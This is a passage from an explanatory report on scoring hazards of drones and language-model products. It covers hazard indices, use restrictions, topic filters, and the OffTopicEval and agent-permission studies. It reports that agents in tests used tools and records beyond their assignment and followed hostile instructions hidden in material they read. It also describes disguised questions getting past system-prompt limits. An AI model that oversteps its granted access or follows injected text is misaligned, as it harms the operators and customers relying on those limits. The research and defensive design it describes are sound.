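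Version 2.0 tied containment to the deduction more directly. An operator who used restrictions or sheltering to lower the score in a populated area had to provide "enhanced" containment, according to *SORA risk assessment*, a guide from Finland's transport agency, Traficom. The retail-park flight would have needed enhanced containment with or without a festival. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) acknowledges that the old version was stricter on containment in some cases, and counts the new version's simpler conditions as a reduction in the regulatory burden.

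### Disputes about the population map

SORA version 2.0 sorted places into "sparsely populated" and "populated" without giving figures. Shelley's *Ground Risk Model for UAVs* proposed finer classes based on New Zealand's official statistics, and objected that SORA's ground risk could keep rising when the probability of a death did not. Version 2.5 replaced the vague categories with numerical bands, but these created a new problem.

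For low flights, the recommended maps divide the ground into squares 200 metres across. Cernan, Denele and Markert, two from the consultancy Egis and one from a drone operator, give the example of farmland with a single house and five residents. The density is 125 people per km² in the house's 200-metre square, but would be 5 if measured over a full square kilometre. Because SORA uses the most densely populated square, a 3-metre drone crossing this farmland in air class b gets ground risk class 5 and level IV, rather than the level III it would have got under version 2.0.

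Cernan and colleagues propose averaging the busiest squares with their eight neighbours and lowering the class by one if the average falls into a lower band. They want the step to be optional, because averaging can also raise the class. Operators would presumably use it only when it lowered their class, so scores would fall overall. The residents are also in danger while the drone is overhead, even if the surrounding fields are empty, though the danger may last only seconds.

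EASA kept the 200-metre squares and the rule about the busiest square. Operators can submit better population data or calculate their own ground risk class, if the regulator accepts it. Most commenters on EASA's draft wanted to stay close to the JARUS text, so EASA left suggested improvements for version 3.0.

Maps can also understate the risk. EASA notes that census maps typically show commercial, recreational and industrial areas as unpopulated because nobody lives there. On such a map, the retail park would have fewer than five people per km², and the survey drone would start at ground risk class 3 and level II with no restriction, even on a Saturday afternoon. Regulators may therefore enter a realistic daytime figure for these areas. They may then allow a reduction of more than two points if the operator shows that the site is nearly empty at the time of the flight.

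The score also depends on the edition of the tables. *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, 2025) applies both versions to the same example flights. A small multicopter over a dense city went from level III to level IV, while a larger fixed-wing drone on a long urban flight went from V to IV. The flights were identical, so at least one edition must have set the wrong level of assurance for them. EASA lets operators keep authorisations under version 2.0 for two years, so flights scored under different versions can take place at the same time.

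According to EASA's *The Innovative Air Mobility Hub eSORA User Guide* (2025), many applications contain errors or omissions, and the agency has built a tool that does the calculations automatically. Official look-ups can also disagree. For ground risk class 2 or less with air class b, the online calculator from CAA Norway, the country's aviation regulator, gives level I, while JARUS and EASA give level II. The retail-park flight doesn't use that combination. Even with automated calculations, the national regulator has to make the harder judgement of whether the evidence for each deduction is good enough.

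### Why the method suits drones

SORA can attach numbers to restrictions because a falling drone is a fairly simple hazard. Its size and speed largely determine how much ground it endangers. JARUS uses the highest speed the designer allows, since a drone out of control may exceed the speed its operator planned. Operators can count the people below or estimate their number from maps, and regulators can correct the maps. The boundary is a set of coordinates, so software can compare it with the drone's position throughout the flight.

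The method also counts only deaths, on the ground and in other aircraft. It leaves out privacy, damage to infrastructure and dangerous cargo, so the purpose of the flight hardly matters and the assessor doesn't need a list of tasks. A drone filming a wedding and one inspecting a roof get the same score if they are the same size and fly over the same number of people in the same airspace. The harm from the lamp shop's chatbot does depend on the task, and questions about an order can't be separated from questions about mains voltage by coordinates, as one flight area can be from another.

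## Scoring a language model's hazards, from Codex to an operating domain for AI

Drone regulators can count the people under a flight path before they score the flight. Nobody has an equivalent count for a language model, so assessors have borrowed the Hazard Risk Index, a looser method from military engineering that gives each hazard a code such as 2B. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe how OpenAI applied it to Codex, a language model that it had trained further on public code. (OpenAI has since reused the name for its coding agent.)

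### How OpenAI scored Codex

OpenAI began by testing Codex because nobody knew what it could do or how it failed. Engineers assessing a conventional product already have a rough idea of both. Codex could handle two or three interdependent program variables but struggled with four or more. It never produced correct code for tasks in which several processes had to stay synchronized. Changing one word in a request often determined whether the code worked.

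The team then listed hazards, from sources as varied as medical applications, interface design and export law, and rated how bad the consequences could be:

| Severity | Consequences, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", loss of the system, or irreversible and significant environmental damage |
| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability; injury, manipulation or discrimination that could put several people in hospital; serious errors affecting many people |
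| 3, major | Injury to a few people, or serious errors affecting them |
| 4, minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

Standard definitions cover death, injury and damage. Khlaaf and colleagues added manipulation, discrimination and errors of judgement that make people lose something important, such as a loan or a job. They left out trivial errors, such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating. Some of the wider definitions are loose. Category 1 covers both death and "direct harm", which the team defines to include abusive text that makes someone suffer, so one assessor could put an insult in category 1 and another in category 4.

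For likelihood, the team used five letters: A for frequent, B for probable, C for occasional, D for remote and E for improbable. The letters come from *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard of 2012. The capability tests informed the choice of letter, but the team acknowledged that it could not always get quantitative data for so new a kind of system. Number and letter together make the Hazard Risk Index, which determines who may accept the risk:

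| | 1, catastrophic | 2, critical | 3, major | 4, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequent | Stop | Stop | Stop | Accept after review |
| B, probable | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| C, occasional | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept |
| D, remote | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept |
| E, improbable | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept |

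One hazard was that if a programmer asked GitHub's Copilot assistant, which used Codex, to extend code containing a mistake, the model might continue in the same style and add more mistakes. The team scored this 2B, which means halting the product. It then proposed code-analysis tools, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits, and rescored the hazard as 2C, which means senior managers may accept the risk and allow the product to run. The team named red-teaming and human evaluation as ways to check these controls, but gave no bug rates from before and after the controls.

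Another hazard was that hostile groups might use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems. The team scored it 1E, because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. The proposed controls were to limit how many requests a user could make and to restrict the generation of helper functions. With these, the score became 3E. That change is odd, because such limits would make a working weapon less likely without making it less deadly. But the likelihood was already at the lowest letter, so only the severity number could improve. Both scores are acceptable after review, so the change did not affect the decision. The E rating soon became outdated, since today's coding agents write whole programs. Khlaaf and colleagues expected this risk to grow as models advanced.

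They call the size of the reduction from each control "still an open question", so the rescored codes are estimates of what the controls ought to achieve.

The hazards also included out-of-domain use, in this case people getting a coding tool to hold general conversations. Khlaaf and colleagues suggested detecting this by checking whether the model's output contained any code. A user could probably evade that check by asking for the conversation inside code comments. But an operator could measure how often the check works, which wasn't possible with most of the other proposals.

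### A separate assessment for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes up the harder case of models that, unlike Codex, have no main purpose. Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that without a defined operating domain, a general model has so many possible applications that evaluating its risk is intractable. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving and assessing each intended use separately.

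Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation. A regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. By the same reasoning, nobody should have to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task before assessing it for one of them.

The analogy supports assessing one use at a time, but it makes the result look more secure than it is. A four-seat aircraft can't carry 200 passengers, but a general model approved for booking appointments can still write malware if someone gets past the restrictions.

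Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from whether a system does what its designers intended. In driving, "get into the correct lane for the turn" is a system requirement. A safety requirement would forbid crossing a lane boundary if that forced another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could make every turn correctly and still break the safety rule, just as a chatbot can harm someone while doing only its assigned job.

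The proposed domain has five categories. The last column of this table shows how Khlaaf fills them in for a hazard in which an image classifier for skin cancer, trained on too few examples from some groups, examines non-white skin:

| Category | What the assessor considers | Skin-cancer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | Who uses, supplies, supervises or is subject to the system | End user |
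| Vector | The part of the system or interface through which the hazard arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that could suffer disproportionately, by race, age, disability and so on | Race |
| Assets | Things the organization has to protect, such as data, money and staff | Data |

The users category distinguishes nine roles for a "human in the loop", including people who correct errors, people who take the blame and the "warm body" who is simply present. Khlaaf argues that a company can't count human oversight as a safety measure without stating what the human does.

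A car can check the conditions of its driving domain, such as "no snow" and "up to 35 mph", before it continues. "Race" and "money" in Khlaaf's scheme help an assessor decide where to look for harm, but no monitor could use them to decide whether a chatbot had left its domain. Only the application and user categories come close to defining a boundary. The scheme is mainly a method for finding hazards within a use that somebody has already chosen, and keeping the system to that use is a separate task.

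After finding a hazard, the assessors give it an index code, choose and carry out mitigations, and then recalculate the code. The mitigations become safety requirements for the system. Khlaaf proposes that the assessors repeat this process until they have eliminated all undesirable risk.

The paper never completes that loop. Its template scores the skin-cancer hazard 2B but leaves the columns for mitigations and the new score blank. It also doesn't justify the B, because Khlaaf treats estimating likelihood as out of scope. Khlaaf explains that likelihood is hard to estimate because engineers can measure how fast mechanical parts wear out but have no such failure rates for software, which fails because of its design. The designers of a machine-learning model also decide only how it learns, not what it learns. The paper's other two example hazards are a code fault that makes a driverless car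 accelerate and the distress of workers who label toxic data. None of the three involves a customer talking to a general-purpose chatbot.

### A constructed example: the garage chatbot

This example fills that gap with an invented hazard, and every rate in it is an assumption. A chain of garages puts a chatbot on its website. A customer whose brake pedal feels soft asks whether the car is safe to drive. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and the customer dies in a crash, which has a severity of 1.

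*MIL-STD-882E* offers example bands for likelihood. A is a probability of at least 1 in 10, B at least 1 in 100, C at least 1 in 1,000, D at least one in a million, and E anything lower. Suppose that an unrestricted chatbot answers a question of this kind in 10% of conversations, that 2% of those answers are wrongly reassuring, and that one wrong reassurance in 200 leads to a fatal crash:

0.10 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 conversations

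That is a D. The company then restricts the chatbot to booking appointments, and it now answers such a question in only 0.5% of conversations. The rate of fatal crashes falls to 1 in 2 million conversations, which is an E.

The result also depends on the unit of exposure. The standard lets assessors count mishaps per mile, per flight hour, per year of service and in other ways. If the chain has 30,000 conversations a year, the same assumptions give these scores:

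| Chatbot | Per conversation | Score | Expected deaths per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1 in 100,000 | 1D | 0.3 | 1A |
| Confined to booking | 1 in 2 million | 1E | 0.015 | 1B |

When hazards are scored per conversation, the restriction moves the chatbot from needing a decision by senior managers to routine approval. If the same chatbot's hazards are scored per year instead, OpenAI's table would rule out both the restricted and unrestricted versions.

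Risk falls twentyfold in either unit, entirely because of the drop from 10% to 0.5%. The error rate and the crash rate are the same before and after, so they cancel out of the comparison, but they still affect the letters in the scores. If one wrong reassurance in 50 led to a death, both versions would score 1D per conversation, and the restriction would seem to have achieved nothing.

A real garage could collect evidence on how often its chatbot answers safety questions, which is the part that matters. With these numbers, the score stays at 1E as long as the chatbot does so in fewer than 1% of conversations. A reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen conversations and found no such answer could be about 95% confident of that. The crash rate would remain a guess, because nobody tracks what happens to customers afterwards. If the garage had only declared that its chatbot was for bookings, without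 reading any conversations, the whole fall from D to E would be an assumption.

As with the lamp shop, an assessor working only from the official description might never list the brake hazard. The worst hazard listed might then be an occasional booking at the wrong time, which would score 4C, acceptable without review.

Confining the chatbot to its domain also leaves a hazard inside that domain. If a customer writes "my brakes feel soft, when is your next slot?", the chatbot might offer Thursday. It would be working as intended, but the customer could be driving a dangerous car for three more days. Khlaaf's distinction between intent and safety helps here because it prompts the assessor to require that the chatbot tell such customers not to drive. The unrestricted chatbot may already do so, since 98% of its answers are not wrongly reassuring. Those answers could prevent more deaths than the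 wrong ones cause, but a hazard index does not count harm prevented.

### How much credit a written rule deserves

*MIL-STD-882E* ranks mitigations from most to least effective. The examples here apply the ranking to the garage:

| Rank | Type of mitigation | Garage example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | An ordinary booking form with no language model |
| 2 | Alter the design to reduce the risk | The model picks a slot and ordinary software writes the reply |
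| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | A filter that blocks answers about vehicle safety |
| 4 | Add warning devices | An alert to staff when a customer mentions brakes |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | "For bookings only" in the terms of use |

A written use restriction is a measure of the fifth and lowest-ranked kind. The standard advises against relying on this kind alone for hazards of severity 1 or 2. It also has a sixth likelihood level, F, for hazards that designers have eliminated, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard to that level. The garage's assessor should therefore keep the brake hazard on the list, and should not lower its assessed risk because of the sentence in the terms of use until someone has measured that sentence's effect.

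An instruction to the model, such as "discuss only bookings", is harder to classify. It is part of the system, like a filter, but the model may fail to follow it, just as a person may fail to follow a procedure. The credit given to the instruction should depend on tests of how reliably that particular model follows it.

The standard requires engineers to verify that each mitigation works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. Until then they have only a "target risk", the level that the programme manager plans to reach. The improved scores for Codex were target risks by that definition.

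Combining several measures helps, but how much is hard to calculate. If an instruction and a filter each stop 95% of safety questions, multiplying their failure rates suggests that only 0.25% get through. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call such multiplication simplistic, because some cases are hard for every component and the failures then coincide. A question about brakes inside a booking request could easily get past both the instruction and the filter.

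### Whether anyone can score likelihood

In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson rejects the idea that assessors can predict likelihood with any accuracy. She points out that past data describe past systems, while people usually build a new system because the old ones no longer suffice. Even when a design stays the same, its use or environment can change. Both problems are acute for general-purpose AI, where developers replace models often and users keep finding new tasks for them.

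Published scores for language models support this view. In the Codex analysis, biased completions scored 2B before controls and 2C after them. Khlaaf's 2023 paper reuses that hazard's description in an informal example and rates it critical and occasional, or 2C, without mentioning controls. The definition of "critical" also changed. In 2022, discrimination counted as critical if it could put several people in hospital, but in 2023 it only had to be able to cause mental or physical harm. Khlaaf's example also extends "occasional" to probabilities of up to 1 in 10, whereas the military standard's example band ends at 1 in 100. A hazard with a 5% probability would therefore be a C on Khlaaf's scale and a B on the military standard's.

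Organizations also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. The standard rates 2B as a High risk and 2C as Serious. One US Air Force test centre, AEDC (2026), treats Serious software risks as High, so it would still have treated the bug hazard as High after the improvement from 2B to 2C.

Leveson's claim is too broad for events that happen often. The operator of a busy chatbot can count off-topic answers much as Waymo counts crashes, and can keep counting after each update. Her objection is much stronger for rare disasters and for hazards an assessor has to score before launch, which include most of those in the first column of the grid.

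An MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), replaces the likelihood axis with a measure of how effective the mitigations are. This would suit the garage, which can test its filter but can't trace crashes back to conversations. But the assessor would still need some idea of the demand, because a filter that stops 99% of dangerous questions is adequate if ten people a year ask one and poor if a million do.

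### Many uses of one model

Assessing each of the 165 work-related activities in OpenAI's ChatGPT data separately would be a large task, and each assessment is itself laborious. Khlaaf asks assessors to go through every category and consider how the entries interact. Even with the application fixed and the vector left out, the listed subcategories for users, protected characteristics and assets make more than 2,000 combinations, which is more than any team would examine with equal care.

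Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) have tried to reduce the work of assessing each new use in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. They agree with Khlaaf that the use determines which risks matter. A model that sometimes invents facts, for example, is a much greater worry when it summarizes a contract than when it summarizes a film review. But they attach each risk to a part of the system, such as the model, its training data, the prompt or the use. A company that has tested a model's tendency to invent facts can then reuse the result in its next project and reassess only what has changed.

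To test this, they took five risks from an IBM catalogue and asked five researchers when each would apply. The panel produced 14 conditions, which became three questionnaires: one for the person who proposes the use, one for the data scientist who selects the model, and one for the team that deploys it. Their example is a visitor-centre chatbot that answers questions about a tourist attraction. The questionnaires flag prompt injection, in which a user's text manipulates the model, because visitors can type anything, can see the reply and may be malicious. They also flag toxic output if the model's documentation doesn't mention screening for it. Treating missing evidence as a reason for concern is a sensible default. When an assessor leaves a hazard off the list, missing evidence about it raises no concern.

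The method reduces the need for some testing, but people still have to do most of the judgement. Piorkowski and colleagues leave human reviewers to decide whether a flagged risk is relevant and how urgent it is, and they don't cover wider effects on jobs, communities and the environment. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for AI agents, also has organizations write down how each scenario could cause harm. It lets them score the entries on whatever scale they already use, so two companies could both follow it correctly and produce scores that can't be compared.

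Separate assessments can also miss hazards that arise when uses combine. Suppose the garage chain has a booking assistant that knows when each car is due and a marketing assistant that knows customers' addresses. Each might pass its own assessment, but an employee with access to both could work out whose car will be away from home on a given day. Bloomfield and Rushby note that complex systems often fail this way, through unexpected interactions between components that all work correctly, and that engineers miss such failures when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. Khlaaf recommends additional techniques for this problem, including Leveson's, but the index scores one hazard in one application at a time.

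Risk also adds up across the companies that use a model. If 100 companies the size of the garage chain ran similar chatbots on the same model, each with 0.015 expected deaths a year, the model would contribute to about 1.5 expected deaths a year, a total that no single company's assessment would show. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a general-purpose model should perhaps meet a higher standard of assurance than any one application built on it, because the model faces more demands, even though it is harder to assure.

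This is a reason to give the developer some of the work. A risk-management standards profile from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts a framework from the US standards agency NIST to general-purpose AI. It calls for developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses of their models. Some frontier developers also set capability thresholds for dangerous skills, which apply to the model rather than to a single use. The garage still needs its own assessment, since the developer doesn't know that customers will ask about brakes.

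### Small domains with their own guards

Bloomfield and Rushby put less emphasis on scoring and more on building something that will stop the AI when it goes wrong. They define assurance as a justified claim that failures will stay below some limit, such as one in a million demands. They think testing alone can't support such a claim for an AI component, because its workings are too opaque. They would surround the component with simpler guards, built by conventional engineering, that can be assured.

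They agree with Khlaaf that a specific function makes hazard analysis feasible, because assessors can work out the hazards from the function and its surroundings. They also want the restriction to limit what the system can actually do, so that a medical advice system, for example, cannot query its underlying model about how to make chemical weapons.

For driving, Bloomfield and Rushby propose "micro-ODDs", domains small enough for each to have its own guard. The guard might be a forward-looking radar connected to the emergency brake in traffic, or a camera system that looks further ahead and reduces speed on a highway. A separate detector recognizes which micro-ODD the car is in and switches on the matching guard. The detector must also be trustworthy, but its task is much simpler than driving, and they think engineers might be able to build it without AI. A monitored domain needs a detector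 like this, and Khlaaf's categories include nothing like it.

The idea is harder to apply to conversation. A radar can detect an obstacle without identifying it, but a guard that decides whether a sentence amounts to advice about brakes usually needs a language model, which then needs assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such guards provide only weak assurance.

They are more hopeful about outputs that a conventional program can check, such as plans, schedules and code, because it then doesn't matter how the AI produced them. A booking is one such output. The garage could let the model read the customer's message but return only a date, a time and a registration number. Ordinary software would check these against the calendar and write the confirmation. The model could still pick the wrong slot, but it couldn't output a claim that soft brakes are safe. It also couldn't output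 a warning to stay off the road, so the garage would have to build that warning into the software.

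## Keeping a general model to one job, in tests and in products

A booking assistant that can output only a date, a time and a registration number is hard to misuse, but many companies want an assistant that can hold a conversation. They can restrict a general model with written instructions, a separate topic filter, and limits on the tools and data it can access.

### How a company narrows a general model

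The instructions go into the *system prompt*, a text that the company writes and the model receives before the customer's first message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote such prompts for 21 test assistants in *OffTopicEval*. Each prompt states the assistant's role, the requests it should handle and the ones it must refuse. It also contains rules for resisting users who try to override the instructions, a standard reply to off-topic requests, and examples of good answers and refusals. These prompts don't remove any of the model's abilities. The model receives the company's text and the customer's message together, and only its training makes it favour the company's text when the two conflict.

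A *topic filter* is a separate program, often a small language model, that sorts messages into on-topic and off-topic. A company can place it in front of the main model, so that blocked messages never reach it, or behind the model, to check each reply before the customer sees it. Checking replies adds a delay, but the filter can recognize an answer about anatomy no matter how the customer worded the question.

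The filter usually gives each message a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the filter blocks the message. Suppose the lamp shop's chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 2,000 are off-topic. With invented error rates, two settings might compare like this:

| Setting | Off-topic messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked | Off-topic messages let through | Customers wrongly turned away |
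|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 1% | 400 | 80 |
| Strict | 98% | 10% | 40 | 800 |

The strict setting lets through a tenth as many off-topic messages as the lenient one, but turns away ten times as many customers with on-topic questions. Which setting is better depends on how much harm an off-topic answer can do. The shop will probably favour the lenient setting either way, because customers who can't get an answer complain at once, while nobody at the shop sees what happens after someone gets bad wiring advice.

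Limits on tools and permissions control what the assistant can do besides write text. The shop's chatbot can look up an order because the shop connected it to the order database. It can't issue a refund if the shop never connected it to the payment system, whatever a customer persuades it to write. But these limits don't stop it from giving wiring advice, which requires no tool.

### How well written instructions hold

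Lei and colleagues tested how well instructions alone keep a model to its job. They gave their 21 sets of instructions, for assistants such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, to 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each assistant received 50 legitimate requests, which three people had checked against its job description. It also received 3,351 off-topic questions from an existing exam collection, in subjects from astronomy to accounting. Each off-topic question also had a disguised version that looked more like a legitimate request. The full test, in English, Chinese and Hindi, has more than 220,000 items.

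The paper's best-known figures are English averages for three of the larger models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. These models failed to refuse 12.24% of the plain off-topic questions and, according to the paper's own table, 82.96% of the disguised ones. Lei and colleagues give the second failure rate as 70.72%, but that is the drop in the refusal rate, in percentage points, from plain to disguised questions. Across all 12 models in the table, two from each of six families, the failure rates were about 30% for plain questions and 74% for disguised ones.

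Lei and colleagues combine the results into a score for what they call operational safety. If A is the percentage of legitimate requests that the assistant accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions, the score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of legitimate requests in English and refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of disguised ones:

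R = (99.32 + 28.70) ÷ 2 = 64.01

score = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 ÷ (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An assistant that answered everything or refused everything would therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

Lei and colleagues also tested six closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, in English. The table shows these and four of the open-weight models:

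| Model | Score | Legitimate requests accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight* | | | | |
| Mistral 24B | 79.96 | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 77.77 | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.93 | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23.84 | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 |
| *Closed* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
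| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |

Mistral 24B scores slightly higher than Qwen-3 235B, but it refused more than a quarter of the legitimate requests. Most companies would probably prefer Qwen and add a filter. The score also gives plain and disguised questions equal weight, although most customers have no reason to disguise anything. If one off-topic question in 20 were disguised, Qwen would refuse about 96% of off-topic questions. A company can find its actual proportion of disguised questions only by reading its logs.

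The best closed models, all from 2025 or earlier, did far better than the open-weight ones, so poor containment is not inevitable in language models. Claude Opus 4.1 still answered about one off-topic question in 20. Lei and colleagues warn that a high score is necessary but not sufficient. They altered questions further and got assistants built on ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer coding questions outside their jobs, but withheld the details of the method.

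Assistants also refused off-topic questions less reliably after answering a disguised one. In one test, a human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions and 69% of disguised ones. After it had answered one disguised question, those rates fell to 53% and 3%. Gemma-3 27B kept refusing plain questions after answering a disguised one, but its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 74% to 23%. A test that starts a new conversation for every question would miss this effect.

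Other factors had less consistent effects. Qwen-3 235B refused 62% of disguised questions in Hindi, more than twice its rate in English. Letting Qwen models reason before answering lowered their average English score from 58 to 44, and Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model produce reasons to accept a request. But the same change raised Qwen-3 30B's score from 65 to 89, the highest English score of any open-weight model in the study.

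### Stricter instructions and wrongly refused requests

Longer instructions generally helped models refuse off-topic questions. With only the first paragraph of its system prompt, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. With seven paragraphs it refused 81%, though the rate fell to 71% when Lei and colleagues added the eighth. They describe the effect on legitimate requests as marginal, which is true for Llama, but Mistral 24B accepted 91% of legitimate requests with the first paragraph and only 72% with all eight.

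Lei and colleagues then tried adding a short prompt after each customer message. One version told the model to set aside the text above and focus on its original instructions. The other asked it to restate the request in its shortest form before responding. The table gives the English scores, with the percentage of legitimate requests accepted in brackets:

| Model | No added prompt | Reminder of instructions | Restating the request |
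|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 (99.6) | 95.0 (98.3) | 77.3 (91.4) |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 (84.6) | 91.9 (86.2) | 83.2 (88.6) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.9 (73.7) | 51.2 (37.1) | 57.5 (92.7) |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 (99.1) | 91.9 (98.2) | 92.2 (98.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 (96.7) | 71.4 (56.6) | 83.6 (81.9) |

Adding one sentence to the prompt improved Llama-3.3's result by 41 points with almost no drawback. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than 40% of legitimate requests, and in Hindi it cut Mistral's acceptance of legitimate requests from 67% to 19%. A company therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked for someone else's model will work for its own. It has to repeat the test on its own model, and again whenever the supplier replaces that model.

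*Steering to Say No* (2026) reports a similar problem in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Instructing a model to keep to a limited role made it reject many legitimate questions in some subjects. A method that adjusts the model's internal calculations kept wrong refusals low while still blocking off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues tried a related method with three small models and two assistants, and gained between 3 and 17 points. Such methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use them.

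All of the off-topic questions in OffTopicEval were harmless. An assistant that should discuss only staff leave does no harm by answering a question about astronomy. The test therefore measures whether a model stays within its assigned domain, but not how harmful its use outside that domain would be. Lei and colleagues argue that answering harmless off-topic questions still matters, because a model that can't recognize an obvious one lacks the control it would need for harder cases.

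That argument is only partly convincing. Developers separately train models to refuse dangerous requests, so an assistant that answers an astronomy question may still refuse to help with a weapon. Ordinary advice is a bigger worry. A general model treats a question about soft brakes as harmless. The question is also much closer to a garage's business than astronomy is, so an assistant could do well on exam questions and still answer it.

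### Limits on actions

An assistant that only writes text can hurt people through what they read and believe. An *agent*, which carries out tasks with tools such as email, databases and a command line, can also delete a file or send one customer's records to another. It can do this while staying on its assigned topic. For example, the lamp shop's assistant could discuss only orders and still cancel the wrong one.

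Security engineers limit this kind of damage through *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the access its work requires. An administrator can set conventional software's permissions once, but an agent's work changes from one request to the next, so recent guidance calls for limiting its access to what the current task needs and requiring explicit approval for anything more. For example, an agent answering a delivery question would get permission to read that customer's orders, lose it when the conversation ended, and need a staff member's approval to issue a refund. Singapore's technology regulator and China's industry ministry both recommend least privilege for agents, but neither has made it an enforceable rule.

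Developers also isolate agents from the rest of the computer. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs with network access off by default and can edit files only in the active workspace. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both file and network access, because a compromised agent could use whichever one is unrestricted to get around the limit on the other.

A developer can't enforce such limits on a machine that somebody else controls. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that spread rapidly in early 2026, can run directly on a user's computer with all of that user's permissions. Anyone who hijacks an agent set up this way controls the computer. Many people presumably grant the agent every permission with a single click to save time, which Huawei's cloud division warns its customers against.

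Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within their limits when the software makes it possible to exceed them. They wrote 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law, and ran them on ten combinations of a model and an agent framework. Most of the tests used teams of agents with different roles. Every task was an ordinary request from a well-meaning user, but the agents could also reach tools they shouldn't use and records that looked relevant but were outside the assignment. Liu and colleagues logged each tool call, file access and message instead of relying on the agents' own accounts.

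In the table's columns for tools, resources and information, a score of 1 would mean no violations, and serious violations lower the score more than minor ones. The overall score is the average of those three scores multiplied by a measure made up mostly of task completion, so an agent can't make up for breaking its limits by finishing the job.

| Model and framework | Tools | Resources | Information | Task completion | Overall |
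|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

Limits on access to resources, such as files and records, were the weakest of the three kinds in all ten combinations. Agents often chose a sensible tool and then used it on the wrong record. The company therefore has to limit which records each tool can open, as well as listing approved tools.

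Agents that completed more of their tasks also tended to commit more violations. GPT-5.4 finished more work in Codex than in OpenClaw, but it took many more actions and broke more limits. But Claude Opus 4.6 finished more work and broke fewer limits in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. All ten combinations of model and agent software scored only 0.17 to 0.24 out of 1 for stability when Liu and colleagues hid hostile instructions in material the agents had to read.

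These results probably overstate the danger for a company with one simple assistant. In a separate comparison, single agents scored 0.91 for tools and 0.85 for resources, against 0.64 and 0.63 for teams. Liu and colleagues also counted the use of irrelevant tools as a violation and hid the audit rules from the agents, so some agents may have failed to infer an unstated limit.

An access check outside the model could have blocked many of the violations, however the model interpreted its task. But someone has to decide in advance which records each task needs. That is easy for a delivery question and much harder for a request such as "prepare for tomorrow's meeting", which doesn't define how broad the task is. This is a smaller version of the problem with general models.

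### A teddy bear with a general model inside

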